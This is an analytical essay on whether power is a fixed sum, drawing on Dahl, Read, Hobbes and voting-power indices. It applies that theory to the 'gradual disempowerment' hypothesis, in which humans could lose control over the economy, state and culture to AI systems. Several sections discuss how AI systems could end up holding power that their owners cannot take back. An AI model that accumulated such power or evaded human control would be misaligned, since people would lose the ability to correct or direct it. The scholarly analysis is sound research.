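# Is Power a Fixed Sum? Mills, Parsons, Giddens and Luhmann on Whether Humans Can Lose Power to AI With No Human Winner

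## Power over, power to, and whether power has a fixed total

Political theorists disagree about whether the total amount of power is fixed. Some hold that anyone who gains power takes it from somebody else. Others hold that the total can rise or fall, so everyone may gain or lose power at once. For most of its history, this dispute was about states, classes and elites. It now also bears on artificial intelligence, because some writers on AI risk describe a future in which people in general lose power and no person or group gains it.

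*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI replaces the human work and judgement on which all three now rely. People would end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, even though no AI had seized power and no group of AIs had plotted to do so. The paper notes that the debate about AI and the economy has mostly concerned power collecting in the hands of a few people, and it raises the possibility that much of that power passes to AI systems instead. This seems odd because when a king loses power, we look for the parliament or the general who has gained it, and the paper names no person who gains what humanity loses.

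Whether such a loss is even possible depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what one means by power.

### Two meanings of the word

The standard definition of *power over* comes from *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 article by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. One actor, A, has power over another, B, to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". In Dahl's example, a policeman has power over drivers at an intersection if they turn when he orders them to, when most would otherwise have gone straight ahead. A man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right without him. Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference in probability. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once his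 teacher threatens to fail him for not reading it, the difference is the amount of the teacher's power in that matter.

Dahl also confined power to relations among people, though the "people" could be groups, offices, governments or whole nations. He noted that ordinary speech extends the word to animals and objects, but he set those uses aside for convenience, because human relations would give him enough to do. His article does not argue that only humans can have power.

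*Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, alone or with others, whether or not anyone resists. Someone who learns to drive can take a job in the next town without making anyone else act against their will. Thomas Hobbes used this sense in *Leviathan* (1651) when he defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) puts Hobbes's definition at the head of this tradition. It puts Dahl's in the rival *power over* tradition, with that of the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance.

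Theorists disagree about how the two meanings are related. Some treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others, but Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg thought the two concepts so different that a single account of both would be a mistake. Whether power has a fixed total depends on how one person's power over others affects what those others can do, so the dispute can be left open here. Power over people can increase or reduce what they are able to do. A policeman who sends traffic round a burst water main gets every driver to do something they would not otherwise have done, and most of them get home sooner as a result. If he closes the same road for a minister's convoy, he delays the other drivers so that the minister can get home sooner.

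The political scientist James Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, treats this interaction as central. He thinks writers who consider only "power to", such as the philosopher Peter Morriss, reject the fixed-total view too easily. If power is only ability, then of course one person can become more able without anyone else becoming less able.

### Fixed and variable totals

Power is *constant-sum* if its total is fixed, so that every gain is matched by an equal loss. It is *variable-sum* if the total can rise or fall. The terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Read credits the sociologist Talcott Parsons with bringing them into the literature on power, in a dispute with C. Wright Mills. Most of the writers discussed here say "zero-sum" instead of "constant-sum", but the idea is the same, because gains and losses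 must add up to zero if the total never changes. Poker is constant-sum because the players only divide the money they brought to the table. Farming can be variable-sum, since two farmers who share a plough may both harvest more, and both will have less if they burn each other's barns.

The constant-sum claim is the stronger of the two. Someone who thinks power is variable-sum can accept that people often gain it at others' expense, and needs only to deny that they always do. A single clear case of shared gain or shared loss would therefore refute the constant-sum view as a general thesis. The dispute has lasted because people disagree about which cases are cases of power. According to Read, defenders of a fixed total deal with awkward examples by keeping the word "power" for the part of a relationship in which the parties are in conflict, and calling the cooperative part something else, such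 as influence, exchange or alliance. Shared gains of power then become very hard to find.

The idea of a fixed total is much older than the terminology. Benedict Anderson (1972), in *The idea of power in Javanese culture*, attributed to traditional Javanese thought the belief that the universe contains a constant quantity of power, so that a concentration of it in one place or person means less of it elsewhere. Miyake (2007), in *Javanese kings, dramas, and women*, summarises the doctrine. The power in question, *kasekten*, is an energy present in nature as well as in human beings. A ruler gathers it through ascetic discipline. While it stays concentrated at the centre there is order, and when it scatters there is chaos. (Miyake adds that later scholars trace much of this picture of Java to Dutch colonial scholarship, though Miyake does not think that Javanese ideas of power reduce to that.)

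In the Javanese doctrine, the fixed total is all the power in the universe, and humans hold only part of it. When *kasekten* scatters, the king loses it, but no other person need gain it. So even a strict believer in a fixed total could accept that humans might lose power with no human winner, as long as something non-human, such as an AI, can have it. The thought that "someone must have it now" assumes both that the total is fixed and that only people count towards it.

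Among humans, too, whether total power grows can depend on who is counted. In Machiavelli's account of the Roman republic, as Read interprets it, the Senate and the people could both become more powerful, but only by conquering others. The total rose among the Romans, but it may not have risen if the conquered are included.

Anderson thought the idea that total power can grow probably did not appear in Europe before the Industrial Revolution. The timing is plausible, since ideas about wealth had a similar history. The mercantilists, who shaped the economic policy of early modern states, believed that a nation could grow richer or stronger only by making its neighbours poorer or weaker. Few people now believe this about wealth, but the belief about power has lasted better. Robert Gilpin, a "realist" scholar of international relations quoted by Read, accepted that two states can both become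 wealthier but held that one state's gain of power is necessarily another's loss.

Read thinks confusion only partly explains why the belief that power has a fixed total has survived. People can have some things they want, such as fame or rank, only by standing above others. War is the extreme case, because whatever helps one side win hurts the other. But this shows that power in general has a fixed total only if power in peacetime is nothing more than the likelihood of winning a future fight. Realists come close to saying so, but it is a substantial assumption, and it looks much less plausible for a town council or a firm than for two hostile armies.

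Hobbes shows how much depends on added assumptions of this kind. In the *Elements of Law*, which predates *Leviathan*, he wrote that because men's powers hinder one another, a man's power is simply the excess of his over another's, and equal powers cancel out. This makes power constant-sum, or very nearly so. The definition in *Leviathan* does not mention a rival, and it counts both eloquence and riches as power. Read sees no inconsistency. He takes Hobbes to be giving a neutral definition and then describing conditions (scarcity, little trust, no enforceable law) in which each person's power does come at the expense of others. If so, the fixed total results from those conditions and might not persist under a working government.

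### How Dahl's definition narrowed

Dahl's definition similarly acquired the assumption that power has a fixed total, but in this case the assumption came from research methods. His formula does not imply that B is worse off. A teacher who gets a pupil to read a difficult book has power over the pupil, and the pupil may become more capable as a result. Read observes that the definition acquired the assumption only when political scientists set out to measure power in actual communities.

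The phrase "would not otherwise do" caused difficulty because nobody can observe what B would have done in A's absence. Researchers therefore assumed that B, left alone, would have done what B preferred or what was in B's interest. If A then caused B to do something else, they had evidence of A's power. The best place to look was an open dispute, and Nelson Polsby, one of the researchers, recommended direct conflict as the nearest thing available to an experiment. This is a sensible way to get data, but a study built on it records who wins and who loses. It misses the cases without a contest, where A changes what B does and both are stronger afterwards.

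The best-known study of this kind was Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), on New Haven. David Baldwin writes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted the people whose proposals succeeded as the most influential. Different people were most influential in each field, which Dahl took as evidence against rule by a single elite.

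Dahl's critics replied that he had looked for power in too few places, in what became known as the "faces of power" debate. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a second face of power, the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. In 1974, Steven Lukes added a third, the ability to shape what people want so that they never object. Both criticisms made it easier to see inequality that Dahl's method had missed. Both also continued to link power with conflict, and Lukes made the link closer, since under his definition A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests.

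Read concludes that this definition practically required a fixed total. That seems slightly too strong. Harming someone's interests does not necessarily reduce their power, and even when it does, B may not lose as much as A gains. A landlord who forces up a rent harms the tenant, but the landlord's power does not necessarily grow by a matching amount. Lukes's definition did, by its wording, exclude any exercise of power that benefits the person subject to it, and so excluded many cases in which both sides might gain.

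Lukes later gave up the definition. In the 2005 edition of his book, he allowed that power can affect other people's interests for good or ill, and Baldwin reports his examples of seat belts, teaching and parenting. Read suspects that Lukes also changed his view because people who want to end their own oppression need power to do it, and if power always harms those subject to it, the most they can hope for is a change of masters.

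Baldwin objects to the usual story of the debate, in which Dahl's critics exposed a defective concept. He points out that Bachrach and Baratz never cited the 1957 article and attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. Lukes has answered that the 1957 concept was too broad to have guided the New Haven research. He may be right, but this does not support the fixed-total view, because a concept that broad does not imply that every gain is someone's loss. In 1962 William Riker proposed to analyse democratic politics as a purely zero-sum game. He admitted that the participants have advantages in common, but set them aside because doing so left him with the single, precise problem of how to win.

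### What the answer turns on

Whether humans could lose power with no human winner depends on how one measures power. Measuring it by who prevails over whom will usually make one party's loss appear as another's win, and a loss shared by everyone will be hard to see. But if power is measured by what people are able to bring about, they might all lose it together, much as everyone would lose if a harvest failed.

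Whether power has a fixed total also depends on who can hold it. Dahl counted people and their organisations, while the Javanese doctrine also gave the rest of nature a share. Read borrows John Locke's example of fire, which has the power to melt gold. Nobody thinks fire has this power at the gold's expense, and Read infers that the question of gains and losses makes sense only among agents that want things, deliberate and choose. An AI system that met this condition might be the missing winner. If no AI system meets it, the power humans had lost would have no new holder.

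The remaining question is whether a society's power is also its members' power. A country might build more, produce more and defend itself better than ever through organisations in which most of its inhabitants no longer decided anything. Its people would have gained power if the country's achievements count as theirs, but lost it if their power is measured by what each of them can still bring about.

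## Gradual disempowerment and the question of who gains

The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment first circulated in January 2025. Later that year Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it to the International Conference on Machine Learning, which published it as a position paper, a kind of paper that argues for a view and need not report an experiment. Their argument comes down to five steps:

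1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people's work, taxes, service and attention.
2. AI systems can replace that participation.
3. Once they do, firms, governments and media have less reason to give people what they want.
4. Losses of influence in one of the three systems speed up losses in the other two.
5. No group of people keeps control of the result.

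The first four steps explain how most people might lose power. Only the fifth rules out a human winner, and it does not follow from the others.

### Why institutions look after people

People influence institutions partly on purpose, when they vote or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues also stress influence that nobody has to exercise. A factory owner who needs workers has a reason to want them healthy and able to read. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason not to ruin them. The importance of this influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to manage without it.

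Most people get their income by working, and firms compete for the money they spend. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, wages fall and firms have less reason to make what wage earners want. People also lose their part in economic decisions if AI systems take over hiring, buying and investing. These two losses fall on different people. A clerk whose job disappears loses income and bargaining power, while the firm's directors may become richer. The directors lose power only if AI systems take over their decisions too.

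Culture has also depended on people, because songs, beliefs and habits spread when people like them enough to repeat them, and a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends not to last. AI systems can produce stories and arguments in any quantity and fit them to each reader. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change how culture evolves. An idea could spread by holding people's attention or exploiting their weaknesses, even if it leaves them worse off. Media companies already have some incentive to produce such material, and AI would let them do it more effectively.

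A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and those people can refuse. If AI-run firms pay most of the tax, and AI systems do the work of officials and police, a government can ignore its citizens much more easily. The feared result is a capable, AI-run bureaucracy in which democratic participation no longer makes a difference, though elections might well continue.

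The fourth step gives a reason to doubt that a healthy state would correct an economy that had gone wrong, for example by taxing automated firms and paying everyone an income. A government that raises most of its revenue from those firms has a strong reason to keep them content, and voters learn about the problem through media that the same firms may own. Economic power affects both policy and what people believe, and those beliefs affect what people buy and how they vote.

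The third step is probably the least secure of the four. Rich societies look after many people whose work they do not need, including the very old and the severely disabled, so sympathy and law must provide some of the protection that leverage does. But pensioners have votes, savings and children with jobs, so their treatment is weak evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone's work.

### Is there a human winner?

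If the first four steps are right, a dictator with an automated army and tax base would need almost nobody's consent, and could be more powerful than any dictator in history. Most people would have lost their influence, as the argument predicts, but one person would have gained a great deal.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose power, including shareholders, chief executives and heads of state. Their conclusion would be false if a few hundred people could still command resources and decide what happened, so the argument requires that no human group keeps control. They claim only that this could happen. Some people could still gain along the way, since an owner could grow rich for twenty years and then lose control of the firms that produced the wealth. The argument relies on the prediction that people will lose their place in economic and political decisions,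 as well as their jobs. This prediction must hold for directors and ministers as well as clerks, because otherwise there would be a human winner.

An earlier paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes the two futures. It considers what happens as AI systems become more "agentic", meaning that they need less instruction about how to reach a goal, act with less human mediation, behave as though they had a measurable objective, and plan further ahead. A system can be agentic in this sense without being conscious. A search engine finds articles that the user must then read and compare, whereas a more agentic system takes a topic and returns a finished literature review.

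Agentic AI systems could weaken a community's ability to govern itself in two ways. First, power might diffuse away from all humans. A country could openly hand its tax policy to an AI system, or separate groups could each gradually delegate more of their work. The overall risk might be serious even if no single group saw enough risk to worry. Second, power might concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", a loose set of developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control widely used algorithms and can turn that control into political influence. Chan and colleagues think agentic systems could increase this concentration because large industrial laboratories are best placed to build them, and because the systems could do work that earlier software could not, such as running a business.

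Both futures begin when someone hands a task to a machine, and they differ in whether that person can still direct it. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the person can. Objectives are hard to specify correctly, and a system trained on the right one may still behave quite differently in new surroundings. Someone who can follow each of its decisions may also be unable to work out the plan behind a long series of them. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they add that self-government requires people to understand the reasons for decisions. A community that cannot find out why its tax rate rose has therefore lost some of its self-government, even if the new rate is a good one.

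The two possibilities could also happen in sequence. The first owners of highly capable systems might gain power over everyone else while they still understood what the systems were doing, then lose it as they delegated more. An observer who looked only at the early years would see power concentrating and might conclude that the no-winner hypothesis was wrong.

### Two futures, two sets of remedies

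A company's AI system might run most of a country's freight. If the directors can still tell the system what to do, they have gained power, and the public can take some of it back by breaking up the company, taxing it or making its directors answer to an elected body. If the directors cannot control the system, nationalising the company gives the public a freight network that it cannot control either. In that case, somebody has to make the system controllable or stop using it to run freight.

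Chan and colleagues discuss measures of both sorts, without matching them to the two futures. One is to bar systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and the military, which would limit how much control anyone could hand over. Another is to put AI development and the use of training data under more democratic control, which would limit what a small group could do with the technology. Limits on computing power might slow the process and leave more time for either kind of measure, but they would reduce privacy somewhat, because the authorities would have to track who was using the machines.

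These remedies can work against each other. A government worried about concentration might open the most capable systems to many firms, and so create more rivals with a reason to delegate to AI. A government worried about loss of control might license a few trusted operators, who would then be far more powerful than everyone without a licence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards against AI catastrophe might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly regard neither restricted nor wide access as automatically safe. They argue that restricted access can give a few organisations disproportionate authority, while wide access raises the question of whether anyone can monitor what users do.

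### Why owners might not keep control

The main objection to the claim that humans could lose power to AI with no human winner is that somebody owns the AI. If AI does nearly all the work, nearly all income goes to the owners of AI and other capital. They can spend it, and firms will compete for their business much as they now compete for everyone's. If the state takes the income instead, politicians or citizens can use it. Either way, it seems that some people must get rich.

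Owners also have good reason to watch their property closely. Shareholders whose dividends stop will try to replace the management, and they are unlikely to be more patient with a computer system than with human managers.

The usual reply is that competition leaves owners little choice but to delegate. Chan and colleagues point out that a more agentic system costs less to run because it needs less human attention, and may find solutions people would not have thought of. They cite the program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match that included a move that baffled observers. An owner who insisted on understanding every such move before allowing it would give up much of the benefit. Generals have a similar problem if they think an enemy will act without waiting for human approval.

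Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a problem of collective action. Each firm or state may prefer to be careful but expect to fall behind if it alone is careful. They think legal liability, agreements between rivals and customers' demand for reliable products can change these incentives, so competition does not always reduce safety. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is less hopeful. He thinks people would hand over power even if each AI system were faithful to its user and developer, and would continue until AI systems controlled the future and an ever-larger share of its resources.

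Competition explains why owners would stop making decisions, but it does not show that they would lose power. People with savings in an index fund make no decisions at the companies they partly own, yet they still get richer when those companies do well. To answer the objection, one must also show that owners could not take their authority back. The difficulty of controlling agentic systems matters here because owners who cannot tell whether a system is still working for them cannot tell when to replace it. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their title to the firm, so that title protects them less if AI systems run both and no human can direct those systems.

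The reply that competition pushes people to delegate to AI is weakest where power is most concentrated. A firm without a serious rival can accept slow human oversight, and so can a government that no other state threatens. If one group wins outright, there is a human winner, and that winner no longer faces the main pressure to give up control. A world of several evenly matched firms or states is therefore more likely to end without a human winner than one where a single firm or state gets far ahead early.

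### Would people let it happen?

Many people would notice that they were losing influence, and some would fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave this out. In his reading, they contain only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, with nothing to slow the process, so society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

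Jedlička observes that people act on what they believe is happening. If depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's work could transform politics well before AI itself does. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological threshold, whether or not anyone ever reaches it. A prediction of disempowerment might even prove false because it frightened enough people into preventing the outcome.

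Jedlička's historical cases include the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the English farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent ones include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the contract demands of Hollywood's screenwriters in 2023. These cases show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works, and Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He thinks today's threatened workers may do better because many are skilled professionals who can organise. But a strike puts little pressure on employers who don't need the strikers' work.

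He also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and workers' rights, the Chinese Communist Party firmly controls the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Early choices can also lock a country into one path, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. If countries take different paths, people in some of them might keep their influence while people elsewhere lose it. This weakens the case for a global loss, though military or economic rivalry could still push slower countries to follow faster ones.

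In the same critique, Jedlička imagines a conflict between "anti-AI radicals" and an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs, their employees and the many other firms whose income depends on the industry. If the loyalists won, they would gain power as their opponents lost it, so there would be a human winner. But they might keep that power only while AI-run firms still needed them, and a long conflict would give both sides a military reason to delegate more to AI.

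Kulveit and colleagues argue that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would put down a revolt, though Jedlička thinks they treat this only in passing. They may be right about a late revolt, but their argument does not cover an early one. If people react to what they expect, as Jedlička argues, they may revolt while the police and the army still consist of people who can refuse orders.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues replied to a related charge, that warnings about agentic AI treat technology as a force people cannot resist. They accepted that this way of thinking is dangerous and insisted that giving up power to AI would result from collective human decisions. They argued that one can campaign to ban a use of AI and still study how to limit the harm if the campaign fails. This is a good defence of describing where present incentives lead, but it does not help anyone estimate how likely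 the outcome is, because a forecast has to take resistance into account.

Jedlička calls his own framework incomplete as a predictive model. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could entrench the order it attacked. His critique is a reason to expect a less smooth process with more possible endings, some of which are still forms of disempowerment.

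### When a loss of power is permanent

Kulveit and colleagues warn of permanent disempowerment, which is much harder to establish than disempowerment that people reverse after, say, thirty years. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and permanently losing every realistic means of regaining it. Neither delegation, nor dependence on AI, nor a temporary loss of control meets this definition. People could be permanently disempowered in this sense while remaining numerous, healthy and prosperous.

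Their notation separates two questions that are easy to run together. They write $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ for the influence that people have at time $t$, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They then define

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F),$$

where $F$ is some hazardous process involving AI, such as gradual delegation, and $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of human agency. The raised $c$ means that the event does not occur. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is therefore the probability that people keep their influence or eventually recover it, given that the process takes place, and the probability of permanent loss is $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$. Nobody has a way to measure either quantity at present, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates.

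Two countries might have the same low $H_{\text{agency}}$ but very different prospects. In one, AI systems make almost every public decision, but voters can still replace them and enough people remember how to do the work. In the other, elections have no effect and the skills have been lost. The second country has a much lower $Q_{\text{agency}}$. But $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is a forecast, so even a very low value does not prove that recovery is impossible, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date.

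This condition means the argument for gradual disempowerment has to show that humans could not recover their power. The best reason to expect this is that people who lose their sources of influence often lose the means of recovering it too. A strike can defend wages or bring down a government, but only while the employer or the state needs the strikers. Owners and officials would also be losing power, but as long as some of them can still switch the systems off, humans have a way to reverse the process. Those owners and officials might not use it for anyone else's benefit.

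Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how human influence is divided among people, and this affects what counts as a loss. If a dozen people commanded every AI system in the world and nobody else had any say, total human influence over the future might be greater than ever, even though almost everyone would have close to none.

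## What makes a measure of power constant-sum

To say that humans as a whole have gained or lost power, one has to add up the power of different people. Money is easy to add up because a pound is worth the same whoever holds it. To add up power, one has to choose how to measure it, who can hold it, and which matters to include. Depending on these choices, the same event can be a loss for everyone, a transfer, or no change.

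### The three choices behind any sum

Write $H$ for the list of holders, $M$ for the range of matters, and $p_i(M)$ for the power that holder $i$ has over those matters, on whatever measure one has chosen. The total is

$$T = \sum_{i \in H} p_i(M).$$

Power is constant-sum if $T$ never changes, however much the individual amounts do.

If only humans are on the list and $T$ is constant, humanity cannot lose power, and any loss by some people must have a human winner, even when nobody can say who it is. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't depend on any facts about AI.

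The list raises problems even without AI. In a 1973 paper called *Loss of Power*, the sociologist James Coleman described how people, as investors or members, give corporate bodies direct control over their resources and receive larger benefits in return. He counted this as a loss of power by natural persons, but if the list includes corporations, it is a transfer of power to them.

Which matters a measure of power covers is the easiest choice to overlook. According to Read, David Baldwin holds that nobody can sensibly say how much power a state has without specifying over whom, to do what and in what situation. When a parliament hands interest rates to an independent central bank, its members lose power over interest rates. A researcher who counts only the matters on which parliament still votes will find its members as powerful as before.

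### Relative measures

On some measures the total is constant by definition. Hobbes's early account, in which a man's power is the excess of his over another's, is one of them. If one man has a strength of 10 and his rival has 6, the first has a power of 4 and the second has −4, which add up to zero. If both double their strength, the figures become 8 and −8. In general,

$$(a-b)+(b-a)=0,$$

and the same holds in a larger group if each person's power is the excess of their strength over the average strength of the others.

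Even Hobbes's definition makes power constant-sum only if the weaker man gets a negative score. Hobbes wrote that equal powers "destroy one another", which might suggest that the weaker man has no power. His score would then be zero and the total would be 4. If he caught up, the total would fall to zero, because the stronger man would lose 4 and the weaker man would gain nothing.

Robert Gilpin's claim about states has a similar basis. He wrote that power is "always relative", and that growing wealth matters politically for its effect on states' relative positions. John Mearsheimer, another realist quoted by Read, describes states as trying to maximise their share of world power. Shares always add up to 100%, so one state's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

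If power is measured as a share of the total, a loss that falls on everyone in proportion doesn't show up. Suppose two hostile states have 600 and 400 tanks, and each loses nine-tenths of them. Their shares are still 60% and 40%. Shares may well be the right thing to measure for predicting a war between them. But if both governments want to use their armies to clear roads after an earthquake, both can now do much less. Similarly, if ministers and clerks both lost nearly all their influence to AI-run systems, the ministers could still have the same share of the influence the two groups had left.

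Shares have a fixed total by definition, but Gilpin's other claim, that relative position is what matters in politics, needs evidence.

### Three voters and two rules

In voting, we can compare measures of power exactly because we can list every way a vote could go. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) describes several ways to measure a voter's "a priori" power, meaning the influence that the decision rule alone gives the voter, regardless of opinions, alliances or skill.

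Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each vote yes or no on every proposal, and two yes votes are enough to pass it. The three can vote in eight different ways.

The *absolute Banzhaf index* is the probability that a voter is decisive, meaning that she could change the result by changing her vote, when every combination of the other votes is equally likely. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed essentially this measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf later arrived at the idea independently. With $n$ voters, it is

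$$B_i=\frac{\text{combinations of the other votes that make } i \text{ decisive}}{2^{\,n-1}}.$$

Ben and Carla can vote in four ways. Anna is decisive in the two where they disagree, so her value is 2/4, or 0.5. Ben and Carla each have the same value.

The *Shapley–Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, can be calculated from the orders in which voters might support a proposal. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one whose support completes the required majority. A voter's index is the fraction of all orders in which she is pivotal. Three voters can be ordered in six ways, and under majority rule the second is always pivotal. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

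*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) proposes a measure for the group as a whole, called the *power of the group to act*. It is the proportion of all possible combinations of votes that pass the proposal. Here it is 4/8, since two or more people vote yes in four of the eight combinations.

Now the group switches to unanimity. Anna is decisive only when Ben and Carla both vote yes, so her Banzhaf value falls to 1/4. The group's power to act falls to 1/8. But each voter's Shapley–Shubik index is still 1/3, because the third voter in each order is now pivotal, and each voter comes third in two of the six orders.

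On the Banzhaf index, all three voters have lost half their power and nobody has gained any. On the Shapley–Shubik index, their power is unchanged. The loss matters to the voters, because each gets the result they voted for in six of the eight cases under majority rule but in only five under unanimity.

The Shapley–Shubik total cannot change because every ordering of the voters has exactly one pivotal voter. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, shows that one can derive the index from four conditions, one of which is that the values add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover explain that the index is meant to estimate each voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. Because the prize is fixed, changing the voting rule can only change how the expected shares are distributed.

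Dividing each Banzhaf value by the sum of them all also gives them a fixed total. Banzhaf did this because he wanted only to compare voters. Each of the three voters then has 1/3 under both rules. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, Ireland's share of voting power in the Council of Ministers rose on this relative index. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that all ten existing members lost absolute voting power, though Ireland lost less than most.

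Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, describe how researchers often confused influence with a share in a constant total payoff, and so treated influence as something they could add up and divide.

Coleman thought the idea of a prize suited only unusual cases, such as a party convention where delegates may share out jobs if their candidate wins. When a parliament passes a law, the consequences fall on everyone, and the winners cannot divide them up. If that is the normal case, a measure with a fixed total leaves out most of what makes votes important. Napel is more tolerant of rival indices and borrows Robert Aumann's comparison with maps, each of which shows some features of a place and omits others. I-power, Felsenthal and Machover's term for influence over what gets decided, seems the better guide to gradual disempowerment, since the fear is that people will no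 longer be able to affect outcomes. A share-based measure would suit a narrower question, such as how humans and AI-run firms divide a given stock of resources.

The switch to unanimity also gives each voter a veto. Coleman separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it, and Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the formulas. The power to prevent action is the proportion of passing votes that a given voter could have stopped, and it rises from 1/2 to 1 because anyone can now block anything. The power to initiate action is the proportion of failing votes that the voter could have made pass, and it falls from 1/2 to 1/7. The Banzhaf value, which is the harmonic mean of the two, also falls, so everyone loses voting power overall even though everyone gains blocking power.

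This trade-off came up when Britain and the United States designed the International Monetary Fund. The Americans, who then had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require a four-fifths majority, which would give them a veto. John Maynard Keynes objected that the rule would reduce the Americans' power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. Leech calculates that raising the required majority reduces the voting power of all five of the Fund's largest members, including the United States. At the 85% majority required for special decisions, the United States has complete power to block, and every other measure he plots is close to zero.

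### A device that settles most matters

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla go back to majority rule, but a device now settles 80% of matters whatever the votes. The votes still decide the other 20%. Each voter is decisive half the time on those matters and never on the rest, so the average Banzhaf value is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.1.$$

All three have lost four-fifths of their voting power. Whether anyone or anything has gained it depends on how one counts the device.

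The Shapley–Shubik index does not apply to the matters that the device settles if only the three humans are counted as voters. Felsenthal and Machover's definition of a decision rule requires that a proposal pass if every voter supports it and fail if every voter opposes it, and these matters do not meet that condition. If they are left out, each human still has 1/3 and nobody seems to have lost anything. If the device is instead counted as a fourth voter, it is a dictator on 80% of matters, with a value of 1, and has no say on the rest, with a value of 0, so its average is 0.8. Each human has an average of $0.2 \times 1/3$, or about 0.067, and the four values again add up to 1.

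| | Majority | Unanimity | Majority with device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf, each voter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Shapley–Shubik, each voter | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| Shapley–Shubik, device | none | none | 0.8 |
| Shapley–Shubik, total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power to act | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The last figure assumes that the device approves half of the proposals it settles. Proposals then pass as often as they did under ordinary majority rule, so someone who looked only at the pass rate would not notice that the voters had lost anything.

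One could also list only the humans and score them at zero on every matter the device settles. Their Shapley–Shubik total then falls from 1 to 0.2, so the index is no longer constant-sum. The total stays constant only if one leaves out the matters the voters lost to the device or counts the device as a holder of power.

Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up Banzhaf values. The values are probabilities of being decisive, and several voters can be decisive in the same vote, so the sum does not measure what they could do together. Here the total falls from 1.5 for the voters alone to 1.1 with the device (0.3 for the voters and 0.8 for the device), but that drop of 0.4 does not measure a loss of collective power. If Anna, Ben and Carla always voted as a bloc, they could pass or block anything under either majority rule or unanimity. Unanimity reduces their individual power because they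 may disagree. With the device, even a united group decides only a fifth of matters.

Each voter's own value has fallen, which is enough to show that all three have lost power without adding their values together.

### If the device were a coin

None of the figures in the table would change if the group settled the 80% by tossing a coin. Neither index includes voters' wants or reasons, and the Banzhaf calculation already treats every voter as if she voted by coin toss. The coin would therefore have a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.8.

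Hardly anyone would say that the coin had become the most powerful member of the group. Read is inclined to deny that even animals exercise power, so he would presumably leave the coin off the list. If it is left off, the three voters have lost power that nothing else has gained. If the device is instead an AI system with aims of its own, it may belong on the list, but that depends on what the system is like, which cannot be determined from a voting index.

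The difference could matter a great deal to the voters. If a coin settles the 80%, each voter gets the result they want 55% of the time. If the device correctly guesses what most of them want and does it, the figure is 75%, the same as when they decided everything themselves. If it always does the opposite, the figure is 35%. Their Banzhaf value is 0.1 in all three cases, because changing a vote would not affect the matters that the device settles.

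The philosopher Brian Barry distinguished between luck and influence. From 1958 to 1972, for example, Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers could never change a result under qualified majority voting, the Council's main decision rule. Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. People whose AI systems treated them well might similarly get most of what they wanted without having the power to insist on it.

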